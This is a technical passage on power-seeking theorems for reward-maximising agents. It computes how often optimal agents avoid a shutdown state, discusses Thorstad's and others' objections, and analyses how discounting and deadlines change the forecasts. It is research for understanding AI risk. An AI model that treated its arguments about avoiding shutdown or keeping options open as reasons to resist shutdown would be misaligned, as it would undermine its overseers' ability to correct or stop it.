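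For example, let the rewards be 0.6 for L1, 0.9 for L2, 0.7 for R1, 0.1 for R2 and 0.5 for O. The agent does best by alternating on the left, which earns 0.75. After the swap, R1 has 0.6 and R2 has 0.9, while L1 has 0.7 and L2 has 0.1. Alternating on the right would now earn 0.75, but the agent can earn 0.9 by staying in R2.

The same swap does not always turn a reward function that favours the right into one that favours the left. If the rewards are 0.6 for L1, 0.5 for L2, 0.2 for R1, 0.9 for R2 and 0.5 for O, the agent stays in R2. After the swap, L2 has a reward of 0.9, but alternating on the left earns an average of only 0.55, less than the 0.6 from staying in R1. Because the right is sometimes best both before and after the swap, it can be best for a strict majority of reward functions.

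The condition on supports is needed. Suppose D′ contains only O and D contains only L1. The involution that swaps the two states gives a copy, but alternating between L1 and L2 is an undominated ending that uses L1 and lies outside both sets. If the rewards are 0.6 at O, 0.1 at L1, 0.9 at L2 and 0 at the states on the right, O is the best ending. After O and L1 exchange rewards, the best ending is the alternation, with an average reward of 0.75, not L1. With independent uniform rewards, O is a more likely ending than L1.

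Random transitions can make the copy condition narrowly fail. In the earlier example where trying to stay in L1 sometimes fails, the agent spends 10/11 of its time in L1 and 1/11 in L2, and no ending on the right matches those shares. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness makes their condition hard to satisfy. The swapping argument still works in this example because staying in R1 and staying in R2 would dominate the missing copy.

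Corollary 6.14 is a simpler result about a single 1-cycle. If the agent can reach two different 1-cycles with certainty, then for most reward functions, ending somewhere other than the first is optimal at least as often as ending there. If it can reach a third, the reverse comparison fails. The corollary follows from the theorem when D′ is one 1-cycle and D is every other ending. The two sets cover every ending, so the condition on supports holds automatically, and the involution only has to swap two states.

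The corollary applies equally to O, R1 and R2. Modellers care more about O when it represents shutdown, but O has no special role in the swapping argument.

### From the number of copies to the odds

The theorem guarantees only that D does at least as well as D′, even when D is a thousand times larger. Turner and colleagues left open whether having more copies of D′ in D would give a stronger guarantee. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves that it does. Theorem D.11 of that paper assumes that D contains n copies of D′ and that, for each copy, an involution swaps it with D′ and leaves the other copies in place. The condition on supports is the same as before. Then, in every orbit, at least n times as many members favour D as favour D′.

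The proof gives each reward function that favours D′ a separate partner for each copy. In the small environment, O has three copies among the other endings: staying in L1, R1 or R2. If O is the only optimal ending, its reward is higher than that of each of these states, and swapping its reward with any one of theirs gives a partner. Swapping with L1 makes L1's reward higher than R1's, while swapping with R1 does the reverse, so partners for different copies are never the same reward function. Each reward function that favours O therefore has three partners that favour another ending, and at least three quarters of every orbit makes it optimal to avoid O.

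The observer can turn the guarantee about orbits into a probability by assuming that rewards are independent and identically distributed. Rearranging such rewards doesn't change their distribution, so every member of an orbit gets equal weight. If at most a quarter of each orbit makes O the only optimal ending, and ties have probability zero, then O is optimal with probability at most 1/4. The exact probability, 113/480, is below 1/4 because some reward functions favour the alternation on the left but aren't partners of any that favour O. These reward functions have a total probability of 1 − 4 × 113/480 = 7/120.

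| Comparison | Copies | Guaranteed odds | Exact odds, uniform rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left against O | 1 | 1 to 1 | 1.25 to 1 |
| Right against O | 2 | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| Right against left | 1 | 1 to 1 | 1.60 to 1 |
| Everything else against O | 3 | 3 to 1 | 3.25 to 1 |

The theorem can guarantee only whole-number odds. Turner's informal account, *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, describes an agent with two outcomes if it dies and 51 if it survives. The 51 outcomes contain only 25 separate copies of the pair, so the theorem guarantees that survival is optimal in at least 25/26 of each orbit. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture a version with fractional odds, which would raise this to 51/53. The observer doesn't need the conjecture when every ending is a 1-cycle and all the rewards are different. Each of the 53 outcomes then has the highest reward in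 the same number of rearrangements, so survival is optimal in exactly 51/53 of them.

In a large environment the odds can be extreme. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one in a million reward functions makes it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately. But Turner and colleagues also describe a robot that can reach three similar rooms, each with a copy of the same endings. The theorem then applies in both directions between any two rooms, so under independent and identically distributed rewards, the robot is equally likely to end in each.

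### Why "most" is not yet a probability

In these theorems, "most" refers to a count of rearrangements. Turner and colleagues note that this treats all members of an orbit equally, although some may be more likely than others to occur in practice. Turner told a reader of his informal account that he was not making any claim about which variants people would actually specify. To turn the count into a forecast, the observer has to add a prior, a probability distribution based on what they know about the agent's reward before seeing its behaviour.

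Equal weight within each orbit is reasonable when the observer knows nothing that distinguishes one state from another, so that exchanging the labels of any two states would leave the observer's beliefs about the rewards unchanged. The rewards need not be independent. For example, they could share an unknown scale that makes them all large or all small.

Now suppose the observer learns that the designers want the agent to accept shutdown, which O represents, and that they have added ½ to its reward. The reward of O is then uniform between ½ and 3/2, while the other rewards are still uniform between 0 and 1. Half the time O has a reward above 1 and is certain to be the best ending. In the other half, its reward x lies between ½ and 1, and the earlier integral over that range gives 217/960. The total is

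P(O) = ½ + 217/960 = 697/960 ≈ 0.726.

The forecast has reversed, but every theorem above still holds. The orbit of the new prior contains eight distributions, one for each state that could have received the bonus. The agent is more likely than not to avoid O under seven of them and to end in O under the eighth, which is the distribution that describes the actual agent. This seven-to-one ratio exceeds the three to one that the theorem guarantees.

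A bonus of about 0.27 is enough to make O more likely than not. The observer may also doubt that the designers succeeded in adding it. If the bonus is ½ with probability q and otherwise zero, the probability of ending in O is 0.235 + 0.491q, which exceeds one half when q is above about 0.54. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but suspect that it may be hard to specify one without bad incentives. In this example, their suspicion corresponds to a low value of q. An observer would have to estimate q from evidence about designers, because it can't be derived from the structure of the environment.

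The observer also has to decide what to rearrange. Turner and Tadepalli compare two options in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, for an agent that is rewarded for what it observes at a late step. If every possible screen can have its own reward, the odds in favour of leaving the first room are at least the number of final screens that require leaving divided by the number that do not, rounded down. But people rarely write a separate reward for every screen, so the second option makes the reward a weighted sum of the keys, swords, torches and amulets in the player's inventory. The player can end with a key or with nothing if it stays in the first room, and with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet if it leaves. Each of these last three outcomes is a copy of ending with only the key, so rearranging the four weights gives odds of at least three to one. Both options favour leaving,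 but the guaranteed odds depend heavily on which rewards the observer thinks people would write.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, raises five challenges and argues that such theorems do not support the claim that artificial agents are likely to seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. That claim is much stronger than a forecast of where agents settle, so the observer has to reconsider whether each challenge applies to the forecast.

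Thorstad calls one of them premise shifting. An agent may avoid shutdown or keep its options open without pursuing power to a catastrophic degree, so a theorem about the first does not establish the second. He is right that the second needs a further argument. But the observer who forecasts that the agent will end somewhere other than O with probability 0.765 makes no claim about what happens on the left or right. The forecast would be the same if both were harmless.

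Designer neutrality is a more serious challenge for the observer. Thorstad points out that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build the agent, but we want to know what will happen given the choices those people are likely to make. He considers two readings of "most". On an internal reading, it describes how an agent with given beliefs about its reward will behave. Thorstad finds this puzzling, because such an agent maximises expected reward under its own beliefs and has no reason to care about rearrangements of those beliefs. In the small environment, an agent that believed its rewards were independent and uniform, and could never learn more, would expect ½ from every ending and be indifferent between them. On an external reading, "most" describes how easily the designers or the environment could have given the agent a different reward.

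In forecasts of where an optimal agent will settle, the optimality probabilities describe an observer's uncertainty about an agent whose reward is already fixed. The internal problem does not arise, because the agent can know its reward even if the observer doesn't. The external problem remains, because the observer still needs to know which rewards the designers are likely to produce. The example with the bonus shows how much the forecast depends on this.

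Thorstad raises a further difficulty with his Dreamland example, which replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within this network but can never leave it. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of the endings in each of the other regions, so the same counting argument now implies that agents tend to enter Dreamland.

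The size of the effect depends on how the rewards in Dreamland are related. Suppose O becomes a network of 20 states in which the agent can also stay in any state. If their rewards are independent and uniform, the agent ends in Dreamland with probability 0.868. If all 20 states must have the same reward, because the agent has no reason to prefer one to another, the probability is 0.235, the same as for O alone. The observer cannot determine from the graph which assumption is right.

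Thorstad presents this as a dilemma for defenders of the theorems. If they say that a sophisticated agent would value all the states in Dreamland alike, they give up the counting argument that they used for shutdown. If they say that the agent would enter Dreamland, designers have a simple way to remove the danger. This second option leads to his challenge of threat durability, that a threat with an easy fix is not much of a threat. The challenge is no objection to a forecast of endings, because an observer who is told that the designers have added Dreamland should make a new forecast. The first option does weaken every forecast that treats states equally, because the number of states on each side depends partly on how finely the modeller has described them.

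A reader of Turner's informal account made a similar point about splitting one outcome into two. Turner replied that the results don't change if the extra detail is spread evenly. For example, one option against n gives the same odds as two options against 2n. The odds change when the modeller describes one region in more detail than another, as people tend to do with the parts of the world they understand best. An observer can guard against this by asking whether the agent could plausibly value two states differently, and giving them the same reward if not.

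The challenge of amorality is closely related to designer neutrality. Thorstad imagines an agent that can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Helping is the best of the four acts in only a quarter of the rearrangements of their moral values. This fraction is no reason to predict that a moderately decent agent will harm her, because the observer knows a great deal about how decent agents value these acts. The observer's prior therefore favours one member of the orbit.

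Thorstad's remaining challenge, the wise fool problem, is that the theorems use simple reinforcement learning to model agents that are supposed to be clever enough to overpower humanity. A forecast of endings does not depend on how an agent reasons, as long as its behaviour maximises the average of some reward attached to states. Some sophisticated agents would not fit this description, such as one that wants to keep a promise and so cares about its past actions as well as its current state. The modeller can include the agent's history in the state, but this creates new states and therefore new orbits, and two endings that were copies of each other may stop being copies.

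### Random desires and rankings of power

*Instrumental divergence* (Gallow, 2024) examines instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with a wide range of goals will pursue the same means. Gallow's approach resembles the observer's, since he asks what a rational agent would choose if its desires were selected at random. He finds that random selection biases the agent towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving its present desires. Thorstad reports a third bias, towards keeping options open, and Gallow's warning that disempowering people may not do this, since it leaves fewer agents to interact with.

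The bias against chance also appears in forecasts of endings. Suppose an agent can choose between two certain endings and a fair lottery over two other states, and all four states have independent uniform rewards. The lottery is best with probability 7/24, or about 0.292, compared with 0.354 for each certain ending. An average of two rewards is less variable than a single reward, so it is less often the highest of the three. The bias towards preserving desires does not appear here, because nothing the agent does can change the reward function.

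In an online discussion of his paper, Gallow distinguished between a resolute agent, which picks a plan at the start and keeps to it, and a sophisticated agent, which decides again at each step. He was not at all confident about what randomly sampled desires would imply in the sequential decision that another participant had proposed. Whether the agent is resolute or sophisticated does not affect the forecast for an average-reward agent in an MDP, because its reward function never changes and the policy with the highest average reward from Start is still the best one available at every later state it reaches. The observer can therefore treat the whole sequence as a single choice among endings.

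Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formalizes the claim of instrumental convergence and concludes that it is at least partly true. He doubts that it is very useful for prediction, because ranking an agent's options by power often requires knowing something about its goals.

The same limitation affects the comparison of endings. Suppose the agent must choose between a state A, in which it can stay, and a pair of states between which it can only alternate. Neither option contains a copy of the other, so the theorem does not apply. A is best with probability ½ if the states' rewards are independent and uniformly distributed, 4/9 if they are independent and exponentially distributed, and 5/9 if the rewards are instead exponentially distributed costs. Which option the agent is more likely to choose therefore depends on the prior, even though all three priors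 treat every state alike.

Tarsney considers instrumental convergence more predictive for agents that have a good chance of attaining absolute or nearly absolute power. The theorem with n copies offers a parallel. If one move keeps almost every ending available and the other leaves only one, the number of copies is large, so even a prior that moderately favours the single ending may not reverse the forecast. If the two moves lead to regions of similar size, a little information about the reward can outweigh the count.

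Other philosophers question what it means for an outcome to serve a goal, or how strongly an agent would want that outcome. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that convergence arguments need an account of what "promoting" a goal means. Forecasts of endings need only the definition of optimality, since an ending is optimal exactly when it has the highest average reward.

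Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that an AI system may want power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity, just as a state can seek power without wiping out its competitors. An optimality probability leaves out how strong a preference is, because it counts a narrow win and a wide one equally. The observer can report the size of the gap in reward separately. With independent uniform rewards, the best ending in the small environment earns 0.808 per step on average and O earns 0.5, so an agent that has to end in O gives up an average of 0.308 per step.

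## Adjusting the forecast for an agent that discounts or has a deadline

An agent that maximises average reward will cross any number of states that give no reward to reach a slightly better ending, because the crossing takes finitely many steps and the ending lasts forever. If the agent discounts or has to stop at a fixed time, the crossing reduces the total reward it can collect, so a distant ending has to be much better than a near one to be worth choosing. To forecast where such an agent settles, the observer needs to know how far away each ending is as well as how much reward it gives.

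### A better ending that is further away

Suppose an agent must choose between two branches. The first leads straight into a loop that gives a reward of 0.6 per step. The second gives no reward for k steps, then leads into a loop that gives 1 per step. The agent can't leave either loop. An agent that maximizes average reward takes the second branch for every k.

A discounting agent that takes the near loop collects a total discounted reward of 0.6/(1−γ), counted from its first step after the fork. The far loop gives more reward per step but starts k steps later, so its total is γᵏ/(1−γ). The agent chooses the far loop only if γᵏ exceeds 0.6.

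| Discount rate γ | Longest path the agent will cross |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 steps |
| 0.99 | 50 steps |
| 0.999 | 510 steps |
| Average reward | any length |

With γ = 0.99 and a path of 51 steps, the agent settles for a reward of 0.6 per step and gives up another 0.4 per step forever. In an example from *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the agent picks the nearer of two loops, the one that leads to a printer, whenever γ is below about 0.803. In a related example from *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026), an agent that discounts its costs stays in a cycle and never goes to a goal it could reach.

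Rewards along the path also matter. If each step gives a reward of p, the agent travels to the far state when γᵏ exceeds (0.6 − p)/(1 − p). With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.5, it will cross up to 160 steps, compared with 50 when the path gives no reward.

Now suppose the observer doesn't know the rewards of the two loops and treats them as independent and uniform between 0 and 1, while the path still gives no reward. An average-reward agent ends in each loop with probability ½. A discounting agent ends in the far loop only if γᵏ times the far loop's reward exceeds the near loop's reward. This has probability γᵏ/2, which is 0.183 for k = 100 and γ = 0.99.

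Counting endings is also less reliable for predicting a discounting agent when some endings are farther away than others. If m loops lie k steps away and one loop lies at the fork, an average-reward agent ends in a far loop with probability m/(m+1). For a discounting agent the probability is γᵏ·m/(m+1), which never exceeds γᵏ, however many far loops there are. With a thousand far loops, k = 100 and γ = 0.99, the average-reward agent ends in a far loop with probability 0.999 and the discounting agent with probability 0.366.

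This ceiling exists because the uniform distribution caps each far loop's reward at 1. If the rewards follow an exponential distribution, a few of the thousand loops probably give rewards several times the average, and the discounting agent goes to a far loop with probability 0.93. When endings lie at different distances, the observer has to consider the upper tail of the prior as well as the number of copies.

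### The small environment for an impatient agent

In the eight-state environment, all the endings are close to Start, so discounting has a milder effect. On the right, the agent goes directly to whichever of R1 and R2 has the higher reward and stays there. On the left, it stays in L1 if L1 has the higher reward, and otherwise goes to L2 first and alternates. This holds for every γ between 0 and 1, so the discount rate can change only the first move.

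To find the first move, the observer can leave out Start, which every route shares, and rescale each route's remaining total so that its weights add up to 1. The agent then compares three numbers:

- for O: r(O)
- for the left: (1−γ)·r(L0) + γ·A
- for the right: (1−γ)·r(R0) + γ·max(r(R1), r(R2)).

Here A is r(L1) if the agent stays in L1, and (r(L2) + γ·r(L1))/(1+γ) if it alternates. As γ approaches 1, the entry states drop out and the comparison becomes the one for average reward. As γ approaches 0, only r(O), r(L0) and r(R0) remain. (At γ = 0 exactly, the agent cares only about its present state and every policy is optimal.)

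If all rewards are independent and uniform, a very impatient agent therefore makes each of the three first moves with probability 1/3. If it moves to O, it ends there. On each side, the two undominated endings are equally likely, because the ending depends on which of the two states has the higher reward. The figures for γ = ½ come from integrating over the rewards.

| Ending | γ → 0 | γ = ½ | Average reward |
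|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in O | 0.333 | 0.324 | 0.235 |
| Stay in L1 | 0.167 | 0.172 | 0.200 |
| Alternate between L1 and L2 | 0.167 | 0.134 | 0.094 |
| Stay in R1 | 0.167 | 0.185 | 0.235 |
| Stay in R2 | 0.167 | 0.185 | 0.235 |

A patient agent is more likely to go right, where it can choose the better of two states and stay there. An impatient agent has the same choice, but at Start it gives little weight to it because it comes later. The odds that the agent avoids O fall from 3.25:1 for an average-reward agent to 2:1 as γ approaches 0. If O represents shutdown, an impatient agent is somewhat more likely to accept it, simply because O's reward starts immediately.

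### How the best policy changes with γ

An observer who knows the reward can work out how the forecast changes as γ rises. The rewards used earlier were 0.5 for O, 0.2 for L1, 0.9 for L2, 0.4 for R1, 0.6 for R2 and 0 elsewhere. With these rewards, the right is worth 0.6γ and O is worth 0.5, so the agent goes to O when γ is below 5/6 and to R2 when it is above. The left is not best at any γ.

A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal for every discount rate sufficiently close to 1. Here, the Blackwell-optimal policy is to go right and stay in R2. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has such a policy. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) sets out the proof in two steps.

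The discounted values of a fixed policy solve a set of linear equations, one for each state, whose coefficients depend on γ. By Cramer's rule, which writes the solution of linear equations in terms of determinants, each value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values at a given state is also such a ratio, so it is either zero for every γ or zero at only finitely many points. Because there are finitely many policies and states, there are finitely many such points in total, and one of them is the last before 1. Between that point and 1, the ranking of policies at each state doesn't change, so a policy that is optimal anywhere in that range is optimal throughout it.

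The same argument limits how many times the forecast can change. According to *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026), the range of discount rates splits into a finite number of segments, each with a stationary policy that is optimal throughout.

The segments don't have to run steadily from impatient choices to patient ones. Grand-Clément and Petrik construct an agent with three routes to a final state that gives no reward. The first route is worth 1 at every discount rate γ, the second is worth 6γ − 8γ², and the third is worth (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ². The first is best for γ below ¼, the second between ¼ and ½, and the first again above ½. All three routes end in the same state, so the ending never changes, but it would change twice if each route had its own final state with no reward. They also prove that the better of two policies can switch any number of times, at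 any discount rates one chooses. An observer who finds the same ending at γ = 0.2 and γ = 0.9 therefore can't assume that the ending is the same in between.

The third route shows why the definition of Blackwell optimality isn't quite enough for a forecast. The first route is the only Blackwell-optimal one, and it is optimal at every γ from ½ upwards. But at γ = ¾ both routes are worth exactly 1, so an agent might take the third. Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the smallest number above which every discounted-optimal policy is also Blackwell-optimal. In this example it is ¾, not ½. They note that earlier authors often overlooked the difference between these two thresholds.

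### How close to 1 is close enough

An observer who knows that γ is above the Blackwell discount factor can use the forecast for average reward, since every Blackwell-optimal policy also has the highest average reward. Finding the Blackwell discount factor exactly means comparing policies at every γ, so Grand-Clément and Petrik looked for a simpler upper limit. Suppose the environment has S states and all its probabilities and rewards are fractions with the common denominator m. Let r be the largest numerator among the rewards, ignoring signs. Then the Blackwell discount factor is less than

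1 − 1/(2·N^(N/2+2)·(L+1)^N), where N = 2S − 1 and L = 2S·r·m^(2S)·4^S.

The bound holds because a discount rate at which two policies tie is a root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients, and 1 is a root of the same polynomial. Two different roots of such a polynomial cannot be arbitrarily close.

In the example above, multiplying the rewards by ten makes them whole numbers without changing the best policy. With S = 8, m = 1 and r = 9, the bound guarantees the forecast only if 1 − γ is at most about 8 × 10⁻¹¹⁷. Double-precision arithmetic can't distinguish such a γ from 1. The true threshold is 5/6. The formula was still a theoretical advance because it was the first to reduce average reward to discounting without assuming anything about the environment's structure.

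Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, get a far better bound by comparing fewer policies. If a policy is not optimal at some γ, then changing its action in a single state improves it. They therefore need to examine only pairs of policies that differ in one state, and the polynomials for these pairs have a lower degree and smaller coefficients. For n states, whole-number rewards of size at most W and transition probabilities with common denominator M, the ratio (1−γ)/γ at the Blackwell threshold is at least

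1/(4·W·Mⁿ⁻¹·C), where C is the number of ways to choose ⌊(n+1)/2⌋ items from n + 1.

In the example, W = 9, M = 1 and C = 126, so any γ above 0.99978 is enough. But the bound becomes impractical as the environment grows. With 100 states and the same range of rewards, it requires 1 − γ to be below about 10⁻³¹, even if all transitions are deterministic.

But forecasting endings does not require Blackwell optimality. If one ending has a higher average reward than all the others, any policy that maximises average reward leads to it. For deterministic environments, Allamigeon and colleagues cite a result of Zwick and Paterson that discounted-optimal policies also maximise average reward once 1/(1−γ) exceeds 8Wn³. With 100 states and W = 9, the result applies when 1 − γ is below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸. As γ moves closer to 1, the best policy may still change, but only between policies with the same average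 reward.

An observer who knows the gap between the best and second-best endings can do better still in a deterministic environment. Let the rewards lie between 0 and 1, let Δ be the gap in average reward, and suppose that no route visits more than m + 1 different states. The agent is certain to choose the best ending if

γᵐ > 1/(1 + Δ).

To see why, we can multiply each discounted total by 1−γ so that the weights on the steps add up to 1. A route to the best ending, with average g, consists of d steps and then a cycle of c states. The cycle has total weight γᵈ. Within each lap, the last state has γᶜ⁻¹ times the weight of the first, so the cycle contributes at least γᵈ⁺ᶜ⁻¹·g. Since d + c is at most m + 1, the route is worth at least γᵐ·g. Applying the same reasoning to how far each reward falls short of 1 shows that a route to an ending with average h is worth at most 1 − γᵐ(1−h). The lower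 bound for the best ending exceeds this upper bound when γᵐ(1 + g − h) > 1.

In the small environment, a route visits at most four states and the gap is 0.05, so γ above 0.984 is enough. If a route could visit 100 states, the observer would need γ above 0.9995. When the discount rate is known, the same condition gives the gap needed. At γ = 0.99, a gap of 0.11 is enough for routes of at most 11 states, while routes of 51 states need a gap of 0.66.

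No single discount rate is close enough to 1 for every reward function. In the fork example with k = 1, if the near loop's reward were 0.999 instead of 0.6, the agent would go far only if γ exceeded 0.999. Rewards on the way can matter as much. In the small environment, if the reward at L0 is 0.6 instead of 0, the agent alternates on the left until γ reaches 0.939. If it is 1,000, the agent goes left until γ reaches about 0.99995, although R2 still has the highest average reward of any ending. A general bound on γ is therefore possible only for a restricted class of reward functions, such as those whose rewards are whole numbers of limited size.

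Random transitions can push the threshold much closer to 1. In an example from Allamigeon and colleagues, restated here in terms of rewards, an agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0, or take a reward of −1 to attempt a sequence of four moves, each of which succeeds with probability 1/10. If any move fails, the agent returns to the beginning. If all four succeed, it reaches a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever.

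An average-reward agent keeps trying until it succeeds, so it is certain to end in the good state. Success takes about 10,000 attempts, and a discounting agent finds them worthwhile only if γ is above about 0.9999. A discounting agent with γ = 0.999 stays at the start forever. Each additional move in the sequence adds roughly another 9 to the end of the required γ. An observer should therefore be most reluctant to model a discounting agent as an average-reward one when the project is long and each stage has a low chance of success.

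The argument assumes fixed transition probabilities, but some agents are designed to plan for the worst probabilities within a plausible range. *Beyond discounted returns* (Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille, 2023) constructs a case in which such an agent has no Blackwell-optimal policy, because the worst-case values of its policies keep oscillating as γ approaches 1. The paper also shows that the problem does not arise for almost all the ranges people use in practice. An observer has to consider it only if the agent plans this way.

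### Patient agents and average-reward agents

When the reward is unknown, the probabilities calculated for average reward nearly always describe very patient discounting agents too, as Turner (2022) proves in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*. A Blackwell-optimal policy always has the highest average reward, so any ending that is Blackwell-optimal for a reward function is also average-optimal for it. The two forecasts can therefore differ only if some ending has the highest average reward but no Blackwell-optimal policy leads to it. Some other ending must then have the same average, and such ties have probability zero under a continuous distribution of rewards.

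So for almost every reward function, both kinds of agent settle in the same ending, and the same is true for every rearrangement of that reward function. The counting theorem for average reward therefore carries over to agents with γ close to 1. Turner points out that the original theorem didn't cover them.

The exceptions are reward functions with ties, such as those where one state gives a reward of 1 and all others give 0. If the agent can only pass through that state, an average-reward agent is indifferent between all endings, while a patient discounting agent still goes to collect the reward. In the small environment, O is average-optimal for four of the eight possible reward positions but Blackwell-optimal for only two, O itself and Start. This is because a patient agent goes left or right to collect a reward on L0 or R0.

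Turner gives an environment in which this difference reverses the comparison between two moves. A simple version has nine states. From the start, the agent can go up through five states in sequence to a terminal state, or down to either of two other terminal states. One state gives a reward of 1, and it is equally likely to be any of the nine.

| Move | Average-optimal | Uniquely Blackwell-optimal |
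|---|---|---|
| Up | 7 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Down | 8 of 9 | 2 of 9 |

The average-reward agent is indifferent when the reward is on the start or on one of the five intermediate states, so the first column counts those six cases for both moves. The patient agent goes up in five of them. Someone who used the first column to forecast a patient agent's move would lean slightly towards "down" and would usually be wrong.

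The way a patient agent breaks ties follows from an expansion that Solms (2021), in *Comparing Discounted and Average-Cost Markov Decision Processes*, reviews. For γ close to 1, the value of a policy from a given state is

g/(1−γ) + h + terms that vanish as γ approaches 1.

Here g is the average reward and h, called the bias, is the total amount by which the policy's rewards exceed or fall short of g over time. The first term grows without limit, so g determines which policy is better unless two policies have the same g, in which case h does.

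Suppose O and R1 each give a reward of 1 and all other states give 0. Both endings then have an average reward of 1. The agent misses one reward on its way to O and two on its way to R1, so the biases are −1 and −2, and a Blackwell-optimal agent goes to O. An agent that discounts prefers the nearer of two equally good endings, however close γ is to 1. Hand-written rewards are often 1 at several goals, and the observer can use this rule to narrow down the forecast when those goals have the same average reward.

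Turner's result applies as γ approaches 1 for each reward function separately. At any fixed γ, some share of reward functions has a threshold above γ. In the fork example with uniform rewards, the two agents disagree with probability (1−γᵏ)/2. At γ = 0.99, this is 0.005 for a one-step path and 0.317 for a 100-step path.

### Averaging discounted value over a policy's own states

Another result appears to show that the discount rate makes no difference at all. Let P be the transition matrix of a policy, r its rewards, and v its discounted values, so that v = r + γPv. Let d be its long-run distribution from a given start. One more step leaves this distribution unchanged, so dP = d. Multiplying the first equation by d gives

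d·v = d·r + γ·dPv = d·r + γ·d·v, and therefore d·v = d·r/(1−γ).

If a policy's discounted value is averaged over states, weighted by the time the agent spends in each, the result equals the policy's average reward divided by 1−γ. For example, suppose the reward is 1 in L2 and 0 in L1, and γ = ½. An agent that alternates between them has a discounted value of 2/3 in L1 and 4/3 in L2. It spends half its time in each, so the mean is 1, which equals the average reward of ½ divided by 1−γ = ½.

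Ranking policies by this mean gives the same order for every γ, with the far loop scoring 1/(1−γ) and the near loop 0.6/(1−γ). The discounting agent instead compares values at the fork, where the far loop is still k steps away. The mean gives no weight to the fork or the path because the agent leaves both for good.

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, use the identity to argue against discounting in tasks that never end. They start from the usual definition of an optimal policy, one that is at least as good as every other policy from every state. Such a policy always exists if the agent can choose its action in each state separately. Large systems can't store a separate action for every state, so they use function approximation, in which one set of adjustable numbers determines the actions in all states. The policies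 these systems can represent may not include one that is best from every state.

Suppose an agent has to take the same action in two states, X and Y. One action gives a reward of 1 in X and 0 in Y, and the other does the reverse. Each action is better from one state, so neither is optimal from both. To choose between them, someone has to decide how much weight to give each state.

Naik and colleagues consider several ways of weighting the states. They argue that giving all the weight to the starting state overvalues the early part of a long life, since the agent may never return to that state. Weighting states by how often the agent visits them leads back to average reward through the identity, and so does letting γ approach 1. They conclude that designers should maximise average reward directly. Sutton, who co-wrote the paper, takes the same view in his textbook with Barto, where the discount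 rate has no effect on the objective once one averages over the states the agent visits.

Solms proves that, in any environment, a discounted-optimal policy has the highest mean value when all states are weighted equally, so discounting does maximise a single number. But the proof compares an optimal policy with all others, so it assumes that the agent can represent an optimal policy. When it can't, equal weights still identify a best policy among those it can represent, but which policy is best depends on the choice of weights. Naik and colleagues regard choosing the weights as changing the task, because it amounts to giving the agent a different distribution of starting states.

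There are also practical reasons to discount. Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that methods for solving discounted problems work in any finite MDP, while most recent algorithms for average reward require assumptions that are hard to check. They add that a discount rate is a reasonable part of the problem in some applications, such as finance. Discounting exactly models a constant risk of being stopped. If each step is followed by another with probability γ, the expected total reward equals the discounted total, and an agent with γ = 0.99 lasts 100 steps on average.

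The argument of Naik and colleagues is persuasive as advice to designers, who would rarely want an agent to settle for 0.6 forever to save 51 steps, but it is weaker as an objection to forecasts. An observer who asks what an optimal agent will do from a known start has already put all the weight on that state. This weighting isn't arbitrary in an environment with irreversible moves, because the agent makes its most important choice in a state to which it never returns. Naik and colleagues are mostly concerned with environments where the long-run distribution doesn't depend on the start, so early mistakes have no lasting effect.

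Their argument does give the observer a reason to check how the designers used the discount rate, γ. If they chose γ to make learning stable and then selected the agent with the highest undiscounted score, γ may be a poor predictor of the agent's behavior. Naik and colleagues add that designers can't just set γ very high to be safe, because most learning algorithms become unstable as γ approaches 1, and how high it needs to be depends on the environment, which nobody knows in advance.

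### Fixed deadlines

An agent may also have a deadline, a known number of steps T after which nothing counts. The best action can then depend on how much time is left, so the argument that a fixed policy must eventually repeat itself no longer applies.

At the fork, the near loop yields a total reward of 0.6T by the deadline and the far loop yields T − k. The agent goes far if k is less than 0.4T, so a path of 100 steps is worth crossing only if the deadline is more than 250 steps away. If the two rewards are unknown and uniformly distributed, the agent goes far with probability (1 − k/T)/2. For a discounting agent, the probability has the same form, with γᵏ in place of 1 − k/T. Many training set-ups have both a discount and a deadline, which together limit the agent more than either does alone. With γ = 0.99 alone, the agent crosses at most 50 steps, and with a deadline of 100 steps alone,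 it crosses at most 39 for a strict gain. With both, it crosses at most 29.

With the rewards from the earlier example, short deadlines produce some irregular forecasts in the small environment. Counting Start as the first step, the agent prefers O when T is 6 and R2 when T is 8. When T is 9, alternating on the left does as well as R2, because the agent can visit L2 four times and L1 only three. From T = 10 onwards, R2 is best.

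With a long deadline, the agent spends nearly all its time in the ending with the highest average reward. Economists call such results turnpike theorems, after the fast road that a driver joins soon after setting out and leaves shortly before arriving. For deterministic environments, the observer can prove one by counting. Suppose there are n states with rewards between 0 and 1, the best reachable cycle has average reward g, and every other cycle averages at most g − Δ.

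1. Any walk of T steps splits into cycles and a remainder that visits no state twice. The remainder has at most n steps, each worth at most 1.
2. If the agent spends m steps on cycles other than the best, its total is therefore at most n + gT − Δm.
3. It could instead have gone straight to a best cycle and repeated it until the deadline, for a total of at least gT − n.
4. An optimal agent does at least as well as that, so m is at most 2n/Δ.

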